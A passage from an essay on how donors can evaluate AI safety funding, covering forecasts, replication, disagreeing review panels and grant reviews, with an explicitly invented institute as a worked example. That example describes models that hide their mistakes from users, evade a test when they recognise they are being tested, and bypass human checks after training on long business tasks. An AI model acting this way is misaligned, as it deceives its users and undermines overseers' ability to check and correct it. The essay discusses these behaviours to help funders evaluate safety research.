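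| Project | Outcome | Request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes report using its tools in official tests | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
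| Abram Demski's theoretical research | Two safety groups adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |

The difference between the last two columns is the estimated effect of the gift. Timaeus has the best chance of success without a gift, so on these estimates one would change little. Demski's project gains 11 points for $144,000 and Transluce gains 10 for nearly $2 million, but comparing those gains can mislead. Transluce's goal of persuading two AI companies to use a tool in official tests may matter far more than Demski's goal of persuading two safety groups to adopt a theory. The author warns against treating the order of the results as a ranking.

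Nobody will be able to check the estimated effects individually. If a donor gives Transluce the full amount, we will learn whether the outcome happened with the money but never whether it would have happened without it. With hundreds of forecasts, an evaluator could at least check whether events given a 30 per cent chance happened about 30 per cent of the time, but eighteen forecasts are too few for that.

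An institute could also use forecasts to test its ideas. Suppose it has a new method for finding hidden flaws in models. A supporter gives an 80 per cent chance that within two years the method will find a flaw in a released model that the developer did not know about but confirms. A critic gives 20 per cent. If it does, the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and result) is 0.04 for the supporter and 0.64 for the critic. One result could be luck, but a similar gap over twenty questions would be hard to dismiss.

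The questions have to be ones the two sides answer differently. If the critic also gives 80 per cent, the donor will learn little from the result about who is right. The critic may believe that the method will work but that the flaws it finds won't matter.

### Replication and panels chosen to disagree

Outsiders can repeat an experiment whether or not they think it is important. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for interpretability tools, lists a program by Zach Goldfine, then still being tested, for replicating interpretability papers. It also lists a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features that tests whether a sparse autoencoder finds the components it should. The researchers know the right answers because they made the features, but as with planted flaws, success on the benchmark may not carry over to real models.

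A donor who uses replication as a measure should pay for the attempts and choose which results to test. If outsiders report only successes, five successful replications could come from five attempts or from twenty. The donor should also record how much help the outsiders needed from the method's inventors.

A donor could ask a panel of people who disagree with one another to rate arguments that nobody can test yet. No alignment funder appears to have published the results of such a panel. The closest thing in regular use may be the yearly *Shallow review*, which points readers to existing critiques of research agendas but doesn't collect opponents' ratings of the same papers.

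Suppose three reviewers who think theory is essential and three who trust only experiments each rate two theoretical papers out of 10.

| | Reviewers who favour theory | Reviewers who favour experiments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 9, 8, 9 | 2, 1, 2 | 5.2 |
| Paper B | 5, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.2 |

Papers A and B have the same average, but the donor should treat them very differently. Paper A may be a major advance if the first group is right about theory, while nobody thinks paper B is one. A donor who funded only papers with broad support would end up with many papers like B.

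The reviewers who favour experiments could also rank the paper against other theoretical work. A reviewer who gives most theory a 1 may still rank paper A first among the last ten theoretical papers. If reviewers on both sides rank it first, the donor learns of an agreement that the scores don't show. Reviewers should write down beforehand what result would change their minds.

### Reviews of past grants

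Funders can review their past decisions, but AI safety changes quickly. In a comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel points out that interpretability research can come in and out of fashion within a few years, which makes each cost-effectiveness estimate less useful. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, relies on studies that ran for longer than most AI safety research has existed.

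A modest review can be worth doing even when there is good reason not to expect precise figures. Anyone can compare Meyer's 2025 request on Manifund with what followed. Meyer promised a way to load almost any model into TransformerLens and hoped to have a trial version in two months. According to a later update, the trial version was out and handled 90 per cent of the old library's uses. The finished version came out in April 2026 under Larson and supported 9,000 models, up from about 200 before the project. The grant seems to have produced what Meyer promised.

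The people best placed to judge such a grant are often among those who benefit from it. Nanda paid for two months of Meyer's work and disclosed both creating TransformerLens and having projects that would benefit from the improvements. The decision was probably well informed, but someone else should do the later review. Reviewers should also follow up some rejected proposals, so that the funder can find the good grants it missed as well as the bad ones it made.

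### An invented institute

Suppose a donor reviews three things its institute released three years earlier. The first is a code library for recording what happens inside models. The second is a test of whether a model hides its own mistakes from the person it works for. The third is a conceptual paper, posted on a forum, which argues that models trained to run businesses will learn to treat human checks as obstacles.

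| Measure | Code library | Test method | Conceptual paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Miss many users | Show interest, not use | Show attention, if the search includes posts |
| Dependents and named users | Best evidence of use | Useful if the test comes as code | Do not apply |
| AI developers' documents | May not name the tools used | Best evidence, if a result changed a decision | Seldom show where an idea came from |
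| Replication | Shows that the library gives correct results | Essential | Possible only for its predictions |
| Recorded forecasts | Can predict future use | Can predict whether it will find real faults | Best way to test its claims |
| Panels chosen to disagree | Rarely needed | Help to decide what a pass means | Essential |

Ninety public repositories depend on the library. The institute's present and former staff own 55 of them, so the other 35 are the evidence of reuse. An evaluator interviews the people behind 15 of those 35. Ten would have used TransformerLens instead and lost about a month each, and five would have dropped their projects. The donor can credit the library with about ten months of saved work and five extra projects among the groups interviewed, and then assess the quality of those projects.

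Three system cards mention the test for hidden mistakes. Two of the models passed and went on sale. The third failed, and its developer spent six weeks retraining it. Only the third case suggests that the test changed a decision, and the evaluator should ask the developer whether its own tests had already found the fault.

The two passes are harder to interpret. To find out how much a pass means, the institute asks outsiders to plant the fault in 20 models. The test detects the fault in 18 of them, but in only six when the outsiders make it obvious to the models that they are being tested.

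Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models have the fault and that the test never fails a sound model. If the test catches 90 per cent of the faulty models, 910 models pass and 10 of those, or 1.1 per cent, are faulty. If the models recognise the test and it catches only 30 per cent, 970 pass and 70 of those, or 7.2 per cent, are faulty. A pass then reduces the risk only from 10 per cent to about 7. The donor should pay for work to make the test harder to recognise before counting how many companies use it.

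The conceptual paper has 12 citations and 60 links from other posts, about half of them critical. A panel of six gives it scores of 8, 9, 8, 2, 3 and 2. These figures show that people noticed the paper and disagreed about it.

But the paper also predicted that models trained on long business tasks would bypass human checks more often than models with the same amount of training on short tasks. Before anyone ran the experiment, the paper's author gave this an 85 per cent chance and one of the critics gave it 30 per cent. An outside group later found that the models trained on long tasks bypassed checks in 20 of 200 trials, and those trained on short tasks in 6 of 200. The gap is 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

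The critic raises the rating from 2 to 4. The critic now accepts that this kind of training causes the problem in today's models, but still expects developers to notice it and train it away. The donor could also ask the author and the critic to agree on an experiment to test that expectation, and to write down their forecasts before it starts.
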